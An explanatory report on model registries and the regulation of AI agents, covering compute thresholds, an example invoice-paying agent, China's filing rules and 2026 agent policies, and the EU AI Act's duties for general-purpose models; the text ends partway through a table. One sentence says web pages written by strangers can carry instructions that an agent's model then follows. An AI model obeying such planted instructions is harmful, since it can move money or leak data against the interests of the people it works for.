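# Model Registries and the Regulation of AI Agents Built from Models, Tools, Memory and Permissions

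## Model registries and the parts of an AI agent

A model registry is an official record in which developers must by law list their AI models, or services that run on them, and keep the entries up to date. China announced the first national one in 2021. The European Union's AI Act and several American reporting rules and bills contain similar schemes. Among software engineers, "model registry" usually means a company's private database for comparing training runs, according to a 2024 review by Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group.

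Many of the systems regulators now deal with are agents, which are programs that pursue a task by taking actions such as sending an email, running code or paying a bill. An agent contains at least one model, along with the software around the model, the tools that software can call, stored memory, and permissions to act on somebody's accounts or files. A list of models covers only one of these parts.

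### Registering, reporting, evaluating, licensing

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes registration as a requirement that a person, company or product be known to a government agency before it can operate legally. The United States applies such a rule to cars, pesticides, medical devices and securities offerings. Registering AI models would immediately give officials more information, since most of what they know about the strongest models is what companies chose to tell them. It would also make other rules easier to enforce. For example, an inspector can do little with a safety standard for large models without a list of those models. Convergence Analysis adds that incident reporting and civil liability work better when investigators can tie a harm to a specific, named model.

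Registration is easily confused with reporting, evaluation and licensing. A developer registers a model by putting it on a list, and nobody has to approve it. Reporting means sending the authority information, often repeatedly, about changes, test results and accidents. Evaluation means running tests on a model and scoring the results, whoever does the testing. Under a licence, the authority must approve a product before it goes on sale and can later withdraw that approval. American law on medical devices combines several of these. According to *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a manufacturer registers and lists its devices before selling them, then reports deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, and riskier devices can also need approval before sale.

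The differences matter because licensing takes far more work than registration. Licensing needs a dedicated agency, eligibility criteria and standards for testing before release, which Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* expects to take months or years to set up. Registration needs a form and someone to read it, but even that can fail. Guha and colleagues cite a sample of American clinical trials in which almost 55% broke the federal rules on reporting results, and officials were reluctant to punish anyone. They also warn that regulators do not clearly separate registration from licensing, so a regime's name is a poor guide to what it requires.

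### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

*Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023) listed registration and reporting as one building block for governing the most capable models, alongside standard-setting and mechanisms to ensure compliance. The same month, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly's *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* outlined a registry that would cover large generative models near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Developers would disclose size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to the government in confidence. They would keep the model and data files, and the registry would require no tests.

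The scheme relied on buyers for enforcement. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be unlawful, so customers would ask for proof of registration. In Hadfield's later restatement, a customer's software might also check a model's registration each time it calls the model, which would let an official quickly halt the model's deployment by suspending its registration. The registry would then have part of a licensing authority's power, because an official could make a developer stop even though developers would not need permission to start.

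Hadfield also explains that she and her co-authors set the threshold where governments stopped knowing what companies were building. They did not claim that danger begins there, which critics sometimes miss.

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, with Hadfield among them, turned the idea into something close to an actual form. Developers would complete it before public release. They would not have to run any particular test, only to share the results of tests they had already run. The main fields are these:

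| Field | What the developer enters | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Legal name, contacts, model and version names, market status, release date | Developer and model |
| Openness | Licence; public access to weights, training data and code | Model |
| Size | Total parameters and parameters active in use | Model |
| Compute | Computation for training, retraining and fine-tuning | Model |
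| Training data | Amount and types, such as text, images or genetic data | Model |
| Architecture | General design, layers, kinds of input and output, any external memory or retrieval system | Model, with one item on memory |
| Hardware | Capacity of the computing clusters; cloud or own premises | Developer's equipment |
| Security | Protection of weights, data and code | Developer's safeguards |
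| Evaluations | Types, methods and results of tests | Model as tested |
| Functions | What the model does and its main purposes, in a few sentences; major alternative uses | Use |
| Monitoring | Safety indicators after release, and what triggers a response | Use |

Only the last two rows are about use, and the first of them requires very little detail. McKernon and colleagues give a sample answer that they think would still be useful: "This model generates strings of text based on prompts." That would describe a poetry generator and an agent with access to a payroll equally well. The monitoring row is more informative, but it covers the model developer's own practices, and the developer may know little about what a customer has built. The architecture row has one item on external memory. There is no row for tools, permissions or the software that runs the model, although a developer who tested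 the model as an agent might mention some of this under evaluation methods.

McKernon and colleagues chose this to keep the registry minimal. They reasoned that requiring a new entry for every variation of a model, including the same model behind a new interface, would overwhelm both developers and officials. A version would need a full new entry if it exceeded the best earlier version in its family by about 20% in size, compute, training data or a dangerous capability, or if enough time had passed. Otherwise, listing its name would be enough. They recognized that old models can gain new access routes years after release, so they proposed that developers review each of their entries twice a year. Under this plan, a firm that builds an agent on another developer's model would only have to verify that the model is registered.

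### The compute threshold

A registry needs a rule for which models to include. McKernon and colleagues would prefer a rule based on capability, but they judged the available tests too weak and relied instead on quantities that roughly track it. Lawmakers have mostly chosen one of these quantities, training computation, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications). The amount above which a legal duty applies is called a compute threshold.

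Anyone who knows two numbers can estimate it. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses what it calls the standard approximation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The six is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, occur when the network makes its prediction, and about four occur when the training procedure works out how to correct the error. Some models, known as mixture-of-experts models, use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, so only those active parameters count.

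Meta's largest Llama 3 model makes a convenient example, because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives both numbers, 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. It is well above both of the European Commission's thresholds, which CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* gives as 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models and 10²⁵ FLOP for the tier with heavier obligations. But it is below the 10²⁶ FLOP that McKernon and colleagues suggested, and the model is also below their alternative thresholds of 10¹⁴ training tokens or 10¹² active parameters. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces a Commission example of a smaller model, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 7.5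 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the Commission's figure and is just below its lower threshold.

A compute threshold is easy to check, which is most of its appeal, but it goes out of date. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight to nine months. On that trend, a developer could match today's model in two years with between a sixth and an eighth of the FLOP, and a fixed threshold would not cover the new model.

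Agents pose a separate problem for compute thresholds. Both terms in the formula are fixed when training ends, so connecting the finished model to a bank account adds no FLOP. Capability thresholds have a similar problem. Guha and colleagues point out that a regulator may find a model below the threshold and later discover that access to particular outside software, or a particular way of prompting, raises it above.

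### One pass through the loop

Suppose a small firm uses an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices, and a bill for €4,000 arrives.

The scaffold, which many papers call a harness, is the software around the model. It builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and determines whether to continue. Here it first assembles standing instructions, the invoice, a list of available tools, a record of the steps so far and any relevant stored notes. The base model, meaning the trained network on its own, turns that input into text. The scaffold then parses the text, which may be a final answer, a tool request or malformed output.

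In this case the model's output is a request to pay, a line of text containing an amount and an account number. No money has moved yet. The request is for a tool, an outside function that the model can call through the scaffold, such as web search, a code runner or, as here, a payment service. The scaffold checks the request against the agent's permissions, which are the authorisations that let the agent act on an account, file, system or sum of money, with or without human approval. The firm allows payments of up to €1,000 without asking and requires a manager to confirm anything larger, so the scaffold holds this request until the manager agrees.

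The payment service then runs and returns a receipt or an error, which the scaffold adds to its record of the task. The scaffold may also save the supplier's account number to persistent memory, which keeps information for the agent to read in later sessions. It then starts another pass or stops.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, express this loop in symbols. Let *s* be the agent's state at a given step, including the context so far and any persistent memory. The model receives only *c*(*s*), the extract of *s* that the scaffold prepares, and produces an action *a* with a probability that depends on *c*(*s*) and the weights *θ*. The outside world returns an observation *o*, and the scaffold computes the next state from *s*, *a* and *o*. The model retains nothing between steps, so its only information about earlier steps is what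 the scaffold puts back into its input.

The core items on the 2024 form are size, training compute and training data, which all describe *θ*. The scaffold's developer, which may be a different company from the model's developer, designs the extract *c* and the rule for updating the state.

### Same weights, different risk

A configuration is one specific combination of model, scaffold, tools, memory and permissions. The invoice agent shows how much the risk can differ between configurations that use the same weights.

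If an agent's scaffold repeats a payment request after a timeout without checking whether the first one went through, the firm can pay twice. If the scaffold stops, logs the fault and alerts someone, the same timeout causes a delay of a few minutes. Scaffolds also affect how competent an agent is, by 8.5 to 13 percentage points on one coding test that Zhang and colleagues ran with three models. Better models help too, as Zhang and colleagues concede, because they make fewer mistakes, but the scaffold largely determines what happens after a mistake.

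An agent's tools determine how much damage it can do. An agent that can only read invoices may misread one or leak its contents, but if it can also use a payment service, the same misreading costs money. A web search tool adds a different risk because pages written by strangers can contain instructions that the model then follows. The firm can reduce either risk by removing the tool that creates it.

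An agent's memory can make errors last. If the agent copies a false account number from a forged invoice into its notes, every later payment to that supplier may go to the wrong account, long after the invoice is no longer in the model's input. The same memory can also protect the firm by storing a list of verified accounts.

Permissions are the easiest part to change. Raising the limit from €1,000 to €50,000 takes a moment in a settings menu and removes the manager from nearly every decision. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* lists human approval for certain actions among the technical ways to reduce risk from agents. Approval only works, however, if the manager reads the request before agreeing.

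According to *How to Count AIs*, an article on liability, what looks like one agent is often an ensemble of instances that run on several models. One agent can therefore correspond to several entries in a model registry. A single entry can also correspond to a very large number of agents.

Registering every configuration instead would be impractical. Ten tools that a user can switch on or off produce 1,024 combinations, without counting differences in memory or permissions. Guha and colleagues worried that registration might overwhelm regulators at a time when Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, held about 120,000 models.

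### What is left for a register of models

If risk varies this much with parts that no one registers, what does a register of models still achieve?

Registering models arguably does a good deal to regulate agents. Hadfield compares general-purpose models to electricity, which governments regulate both directly and through the appliances that run on it. A dangerous flaw in a widely used model reaches every agent built on it, and suspending the model's registration could, in principle, stop them all at once. Suspension is less effective for models whose weights anyone can download because, as McKernon and colleagues note, regulators have no single point at which to cut off access.

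*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) takes the opposing view. It argues that the EU AI Act attaches duties to models and systems as if their risks were identifiable in advance, while an agent's risks often emerge in new settings or when somebody grants it new powers. The risk then increases, but the legal obligations don't change. Hadfield also considers model registration insufficient. She wants a separate register for agents so that courts can find the person or company answerable for what an agent did. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) have since sketched a profile that would list an agent's underlying models, its authorisations and the party it acts for.

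If the invoice agent sent €40,000 to a fraudster, an investigator with access to the 2024 registry could look up the model's size, its training compute and an emergency telephone number for its developer. The investigator would need some other record to find out who connected the payment service and who raised the limit. Whether anyone has a legal duty to keep that record depends on the jurisdiction.

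## China: filing services and classifying agents

Chinese regulators list AI by service. A company files because it is about to offer something to the public, so a model that never leaves the laboratory is never listed. Companies and journalists usually call the procedure "large model filing", which makes it sound more like the registry that McKernon and colleagues designed than it is. Listing services could suit agents well, since a service includes the software around the model. But in practice officials mostly examine the text a service generates, and they have only recently started drafting rules on what an agent may do.

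### Three regulations with one trigger

The filing duty began with recommendation algorithms, which pick the next video or news item a user sees. Officials worried that these algorithms could manipulate public opinion, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. The Algorithm Recommendation Provisions, in force since March 2022, required some providers to file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. In January 2023 the Deep Synthesis Provisions extended the duty to software that generates text, voices and images. These provisions also bind "technical supporters", the companies that supply such technology to a service, as the Han Kun lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*.

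Generative AI got its own regulation in August 2023, the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services. Article 17 requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and to file its algorithms under the 2022 Provisions, as 解 and 赵 (2023) explain in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*. The article doesn't mention a separate filing for models. Officials added that procedure, and *China Trends and Developments* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) now describes a "dual filing" system. In its example, a product has a generative model, which goes through generative AI filing, and search and ranking algorithms, which go through algorithm filing.

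All three regulations require filing only for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". A 2018 regulation on security assessments applies the phrase to forums, chat rooms, short videos, live streaming and similar services, and to any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or can mobilise people to do a particular thing. Because the test concerns influence over large numbers of people, a poetry chatbot with a million users would probably meet it, but the ability to empty a company's bank account would not by itself qualify an agent.

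### Who can skip filing

The Interim Measures cover services that offer generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. After comments on an earlier draft, officials explicitly excluded research and uses that never reach that public, according to 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), in *平衡与发展*. The change helped companies that wanted to use generative AI for their own office work. A Chinese service sold only abroad is also outside the Measures because it doesn't reach the mainland public.

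Suppose the firm with the invoice agent is in Shanghai. If it uses the agent only for its own bills, it has nothing to file, whether the agent can pay €1,000 or €1 million without approval. If it offers the same agent for sale to other businesses, the law firm Reed Smith expects regulators to treat that as provision to the public, which would require the firm to file.

An agent without a filing is still subject to other laws. Reed Smith describes how data protection and cybersecurity statutes apply, for instance, when an agent captures personal data in screenshots or sends it to a model hosted abroad. Autonomy is also a direct criterion in a newer procedure, AI ethics review. Since March 2026, trial measures for this review have covered research institutes as well as companies. 解 and colleagues list three kinds of work that need a second review by experts, including highly autonomous decision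 systems for safety-sensitive settings. A company can skip the second review if it has already completed a filing that included an ethics review.

### How a service gets its number

*广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies from the industry bureau of Guangzhou in southern China (广州市工业和信息化局), is the most practical official account. Algorithm filing is the simpler procedure. Within ten working days of starting the service, the provider submits its name, the form of the service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a text for publication through a national online system. Under the 2022 Provisions, officials then have thirty working days to issue a number for a complete application.

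Filing a generative AI service involves more work, and officials do some of the testing themselves:

1. The company contacts the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration and obtains the form.
2. It assesses its own service, writes the papers and sets up test accounts.
3. Provincial officials check the papers and test the service. If it fails, the company revises the papers or adjusts the model's capabilities, then applies again.
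4. If it passes, the province forwards the application to the national regulator, which reviews the papers a second time and makes its own technical assessment.
5. The national regulator issues a filing number and publishes it, or the company has to start over.

The guide sets no time limit for the provincial or national review. Despite its name, this filing is close to licensing, because officials can refuse to issue a filing number or make a developer change the model first.

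Registration is for applications that directly call a model that has already gone through filing, usually over the internet through the model's programming interface (API). The paperwork overlaps a good deal:

| | National filing (*bei'an*) | Local registration (*dengji*) |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | A public service that runs its own or a modified model | A public application that directly calls a filed model |
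| Security assessment report | Yes | No |
| Other papers | Service agreement, privacy policy, rules for labelling training data, blocked keywords, test questions | Same list |
| Access for officials | API details, test accounts | Same |
| Who decides | National regulator, after a provincial review | Local office |
| Result | Filing number | Launch number |

The Guangzhou guide gives the same steps for both procedures, ending with the national regulator, but in its own announcements the regulator counts registrations as completed with local offices. Consultants also treat registration as the easier procedure. In *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*, Sabio (2026) advises foreign companies that a product running directly on a filed model will probably need only registration.

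### What officials test

The provincial testers get two kinds of account, one with the service's additional content filters on and one with them off, so officials can compare what the model generates by itself with what reaches the public. The comparison tests only one part of the scaffold, the content filter.

The rest of the assessment is also about content. The filing includes a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published the underlying standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, in 2024. It lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, and breaches of privacy and trade secrets. Testers sample at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of the questions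 it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. These targets cover only answers and refusals, so a service that meets them could still make mistakes when it takes actions, such as paying the same invoice twice.

Companies disclose more than this. Yin and colleagues include human oversight, record keeping and cybersecurity among the subjects that dual filing covers, so a provider might well describe its approval rules for payments in its filings. But reading a description of an approval rule is a much weaker check than trying to get a payment past it. In *China's new AI rules*, Sarah Zhao of the law firm Rimon similarly writes that the older regulations concentrated on content safety, algorithms and data protection and gave only limited guidance on autonomous agents.

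The split between filing and registration makes this more of a problem for agents. If officials have already tested a model's content, it's reasonable to spare applications built on it a second full assessment. That reasoning doesn't cover actions, because the application's developer adds the tools, memory and permissions after the test. A developer who gives a filed model access to payments can register the application without a security assessment report, while one who fine-tunes the model to write more politely, and adds no tools, needs national filing.

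### Who answers, and what it costs

The duty to file falls on the service provider, with the "technical supporters" of 2023 as a partial exception. A company that offers an agent to the public must therefore file even if it trained no model. If the agent sends money to a fraudster, an investigator can at least use the filing to find out whose service it was, but the filing papers have no set place to record who raised a payment limit.

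A company that ignores the rules risks a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,700, according to Reed Smith. That is trivial for a large developer. The more serious penalties are a shutdown order and loss of the business licence. Yin and colleagues expect the Cyberspace Administration to take unfiled services offline in sweeps, particularly those that have many users or generate illegal content. They also note that prosecutors have charged the founder of the AI service Alien Chat over pornographic content that the AI generated.

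App stores do some of the enforcement. 解 and 赵 recount that on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading store removed nearly 100 apps that offered access to ChatGPT and told their developers that they lacked the necessary permits. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly's proposal of the same month relies on buyers in a similar way. But app stores can only enforce the rules for products that go through them, and a company can install an open-source agent on its own computers without using a store.

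Foreign developers face an additional barrier because only companies with a presence in China can apply. Yin and colleagues add that officials are more cautious when reviewing products that depend on foreign cloud services.

### The Opinions of May 2026

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full English translation. Much of the policy promotes the industry. It lists 19 areas where the government wants agents, from power grids to courts, and supports a State Council target of more than 70% adoption of agents and similar applications by 2027.

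The Opinions define agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". This definition does not depend on a model's size or training compute, so it covers agents built on small models as well as those built on frontier models. It also includes memory and execution, which the 2024 registry form barely covered.

Item 6 is the most original part. It calls for clear boundaries between three classes of decision:

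- decisions that only the user may take
- decisions that the agent may take once the user has authorised them
- decisions that the agent may take autonomously

Users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them, and the agent must not go beyond what the user has authorised. For the invoice agent, sorting bills might be autonomous, paying one might need authorisation, and changing the payment limit might be for the user alone. This classification is a guess, because the Opinions don't assign particular actions to classes. They also leave open whether the developer, the firm using the agent or a regulator should draw the boundaries.

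If users can authorise whatever they like, a firm can raise its payment limit as far as it wants and still fully comply with item 6. The class of decisions reserved for users would prevent this only if someone other than the user decides what belongs in it.

The three agencies also address components that developers get from others. In Item 9, they call for stronger security management of access to models, API calls and "extension tools", along with standards covering agents from development to maintenance. They also propose a system for sharing supply-chain warnings, which would help if, for example, many agents used the same compromised plug-in.

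Item 4 proposes something closer to a registry. The agencies want to "explore" platforms where agents would have digital identities and declared capabilities, and where people could look up an agent's developer, deployment, interface protocols and compliance certificates. An entry on such a platform would describe a particular agent much better than a model filing does. It would be less useful to someone investigating a lost payment, because the proposed fields don't include permissions, although the declared capabilities might show that the agent can make payments. The platforms would partly serve as directories through which agents can find each other, which may explain the choice of fields.

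Under item 11, supervision depends on where an agent is used. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the Cyberspace Administration and the sector's own regulator would decide which uses to permit and could apply filing requirements, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk fields, such as entertainment and office work, the agencies prefer self-assessment, information reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. Geopolitechs expects entering the market to cost more in riskier settings, with a medical or financial agent needing far more documentation than an office assistant.

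Recall is promising here because it applies to a product already in use, and the product can include its scaffold and tools. The classification is cruder than recall. The invoice agent does office work, which the Opinions treat as lower-risk, but it also pays suppliers. Whether those payments count as finance or office work could decide how much scrutiny the agent gets.

### Are the Opinions binding?

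The official texts don't support the claim in some commentaries that the Opinions are law, enforceable since 15 July 2026. The Opinions contain no start date or penalty clause, and many of their items ask officials to study, explore or encourage something. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), carried on the central government's website, calls them "implementation guidelines". In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official describes them as a concrete measure for carrying out the State Council's "AI+" policy on spreading AI through the economy. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and formal rules can create penalties, and opinions from ministries are none of these. Even the stricter part of item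 11 has regulators acting "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards", so its force has to come from outside the Opinions.

The 15 July date belongs to a different text, the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services, which took effect that day, as Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?*. They regulate AI companions and similar products that maintain an emotional relationship with the user. The date is easy to confuse because two of China's biggest chatbots, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, closed their personalised "agents" the same day. Ma and Zhang (2026) report in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* that Doubao attributed the closure to a "product adjustment". Some users of these agents complained of losing long-term companionship, which suggests how broadly the word "agent"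 is used. 解 and colleagues note that ordinary work assistants are outside these measures, and the invoice agent would be too.

Still, a Chinese company would be unwise to ignore the Opinions. According to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the lawyer Wang Xinrui considers them a supporting document for the AI+ policy, aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and major platforms. Such organisations often follow ministry policy without the threat of a fine, and they can write its terms into their supplier contracts.

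### TC260's guidelines for users of agents

On 1 July 2026 TC260 published security guidelines for deploying and using agents. According to MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026), an organisation should assess an agent before use, secure it before deployment, strictly control its permissions at every stage, and erase all its data when retiring it. The document is a "practice guideline", a type of TC260 publication that is not a mandatory standard, although MLex describes these steps as requirements. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* describes the document's purpose as supporting individuals and organisations in using agents securely under existing laws.

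The guidelines grew out of concern about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers. OpenClaw spread quickly in China in early 2026, and the industry ministry issued several warnings about the risks of deploying such agents. TC260's first draft, open for comment from 31 March to 15 April, covered only "OpenClaw-type" agents, as the title of Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for deployment and use of openclaw-type intelligent agents* shows. The title of the final version refers to agents in general.

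According to Reed Smith's summary, the draft advises companies to keep an internal register of approved agents, with details of each deployment, the person responsible and the scope of the agent's access. It also advises them to log every action an agent takes and scan their networks for "shadow agents" that employees have installed without permission. If the invoice firm kept such a register and log, an investigator could learn from the register what the agent had access to and who was responsible for it, and the log might show how the payment went through.

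However, the firm would keep these records voluntarily, because China's binding filing rules exempt agents that a company uses only internally, and the guidance that covers internal agents is optional.

### Rules since May

Regulators have followed the Opinions mainly with standards. In June China adopted its first national standard on connecting agents, which includes a unified system of digital identities (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). From 29 July to 12 August, TC260 consulted on security requirements for interaction between agents (Digital Policy Alert, *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on Network Security Standard Practice*). The industry ministry has also proposed standards for agent interfaces and for the security of the Model Context Protocol, a common method of connecting models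 to tools (雷达财经, 2026, *AI智能体标准立项，安全治理从模型走向接口协议*). If these proposed standards become mandatory, they would regulate the tool connections that model filing does not cover.

The registration platforms have moved slowly, and a working national register of agents still looks some way off. On 4 November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a voluntary pact in which they promised, among other things, to develop technology and standards for registering and looking up agents. Ao Li, a vice-president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, said that connecting agents across companies and platforms was still in technical validation (崔, 2026, *热点回应丨智能体进入“联网时代”？*).

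The most concrete rule so far is the industry ministry's 6 November notice on phones, tablets, wearables and other telecoms devices with preinstalled agents, summarised in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (周, 2026). The notice covers how agents use permissions and carry out tasks, and it adds risk assessment and more detailed testing to the network access process. Phones already need a permit under that process before they go on sale in China, so the ministry doesn't need a new sanction.

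The notice also covers changes made after sale, which are hard for any registry to handle. A manufacturer that wants to upgrade an agent over the air must draw up a plan, have experts assess it and seek comments before offering the upgrade to users. The ministry also wants app developers to declare whether they agree to let agents operate their apps. The regulator is therefore considering an agent together with its permissions and tools, but only when the agent comes with the device, so the same agent downloaded onto an office computer would not go through this process.

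A much broader rule, a revision of the general regulation on internet information services, is still in draft. The Cyberspace Administration published it in July, and consultation closed on 2 August. Under the text in 卢 (2026), *《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见*, nobody could offer an internet information service in China without approval from the telecoms authority, and a provider could not go beyond the scope of its approval. In 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), the law professor Wang Limei counts agents among the forms that these services now take. If officials read "scope" strictly, a public chatbot that gained the ability to make payments might need a new approval, though the articles on approval don't mention that case.

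Courts may fill some of the gaps. In autumn 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that makes providers of software-based generative AI liable only if they are at fault. The official commentary adds that greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users, as Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. A provider that gave an agent wide powers would then find it harder to blame the customer, whether or not the provider had filed anything.

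China still has no comprehensive AI law. According to China Policy, the State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster work on AI legislation. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that a group at Nanjing University has written the third model law by Chinese legal scholars. In November officials were still describing legislation as planned, and the news reports summarized in AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) gave no timetable. Wang Xinrui thinks narrow laws on typical risks could be useful in the meantime, because AI products are changing so quickly.

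## European Union: duties on the maker of the model

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates an agent and its base model separately, whereas Chinese regulators start from the service that reaches the public. The finished agent is an "AI system" with its own rules. The base model comes under Chapter V, a set of rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that lawmakers added late in the negotiations, as *Regulating AI Agents* recounts. Chapter V places duties on the model's provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. For the invoice agent, the provider is the laboratory that trained the model, even if a small firm built everything else.

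The Act identifies the riskiest models mainly by training compute, which does not account for tools, memory or permissions. The resulting duties are broader, because an official Code of Practice calls for the biggest developers to test their models with the tools and scaffolds customers are likely to use. But those duties cover only large-scale dangers, so a lost payment of €40,000 would almost certainly fall outside them.

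### What counts as a general-purpose model

A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a GPAI model becomes a system once somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. Agents usually have an interface, so the European Commission treats an agent as a system containing at least one GPAI model.

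"A wide range of tasks" is hard to measure, so the guidelines the Commission published in July 2025 add a threshold for training compute. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by a nonprofit that works on AI risk, gives the threshold as 10²³ FLOP for models that generate text, speech, images or video. A model above the threshold still doesn't count as general-purpose if it can do only one narrow job, such as transcription or weather forecasting. The Commission preferred a single quantity that developers can estimate to a list of tasks or capabilities.

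The Act's recitals also mention a billion parameters as a sign of generality. Under the formula for training compute, a model of that size reaches 10²³ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. Larger models reach that figure with far fewer tokens, so the threshold probably covers most models that anyone would choose for an agent today.

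### The presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP

The Act places heavier duties on providers of "GPAI models with systemic risk", which are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and whose risks could spread widely through the European market. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that the model will reach it, and must explain how it estimated the amount.

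According to the Future of Life Institute, the total for this threshold includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data, even data that the developer later discards. It excludes computation used for failed experiments, for testing, and for generating synthetic data that was already public. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so generating a trillion tokens of training data with a 405-billion-parameter model adds about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 8% of the threshold. Running the same model as an agent for customers involves the same kind of computation but doesn't count toward the total. The developer's estimate of the total must be accurate to within 30%.

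A provider can challenge the presumption by submitting evidence, such as benchmark results, that its model does not present systemic risk, but the heavier duties continue while the Commission considers the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as systemic-risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the model's size, training data, compute, number of users, level of autonomy and access to tools.

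Annex XIII lets the Commission consider a model's tools when classifying it, but the resulting duties fall on the model's provider. If a third party's scaffold made a small model good at hacking, the Commission could designate the model as posing systemic risk, and the laboratory that trained it would have to meet the added obligations.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of GPAI models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. This list is the closest thing in the Act to the model registries that Hadfield, McKernon and their colleagues proposed. The article doesn't specify what an entry must contain, so someone investigating a lost payment might learn only that the agent's model was on the list.

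### Is training compute a good proxy for risk?

The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter have criticized the threshold in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the chapter. They say they wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years, many of them presumably well behind the frontier. They want the Commission to update the threshold, set up a quick way to contest the presumption and consider criteria based on capability.

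The threshold can also miss dangerous models, because training keeps getting more efficient and a better scaffold adds nothing to the total.

The main argument for a compute threshold is that developers know the figure early. They reserve chips months in advance and can work out the total before training ends, which is the reason recital 112 of the Act gives for early notification. Most capability tests need a finished model. Compute is also a property of the model alone, whereas a test score depends partly on the scaffold, so a capability threshold would have to specify which scaffold to use.

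Compute seems a good basis for deciding which developers officials should examine first. It is much less useful as a measure of danger, and the Act only partly relies on it for that, since providers can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate other models. The obvious weakness is that the Commission has to notice a capable model below the threshold by itself, because the provider has no duty to notify anyone. The Commission's research arm has published six reports with implications for how the Act regulates GPAI models, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*.

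### What providers must do

Article 53 sets duties for GPAI models in general, and Article 55 adds more for those with systemic risk.

| Duty | Which models | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation on design, training and testing (Art. 53) | All, except open-source models without systemic risk | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information for companies that build on the model (Art. 53) | Same | Those companies |
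| Copyright policy and summary of training content (Art. 53) | All | The public, for the summary |
| Evaluation, including adversarial testing (Art. 55) | Systemic risk | AI Office |
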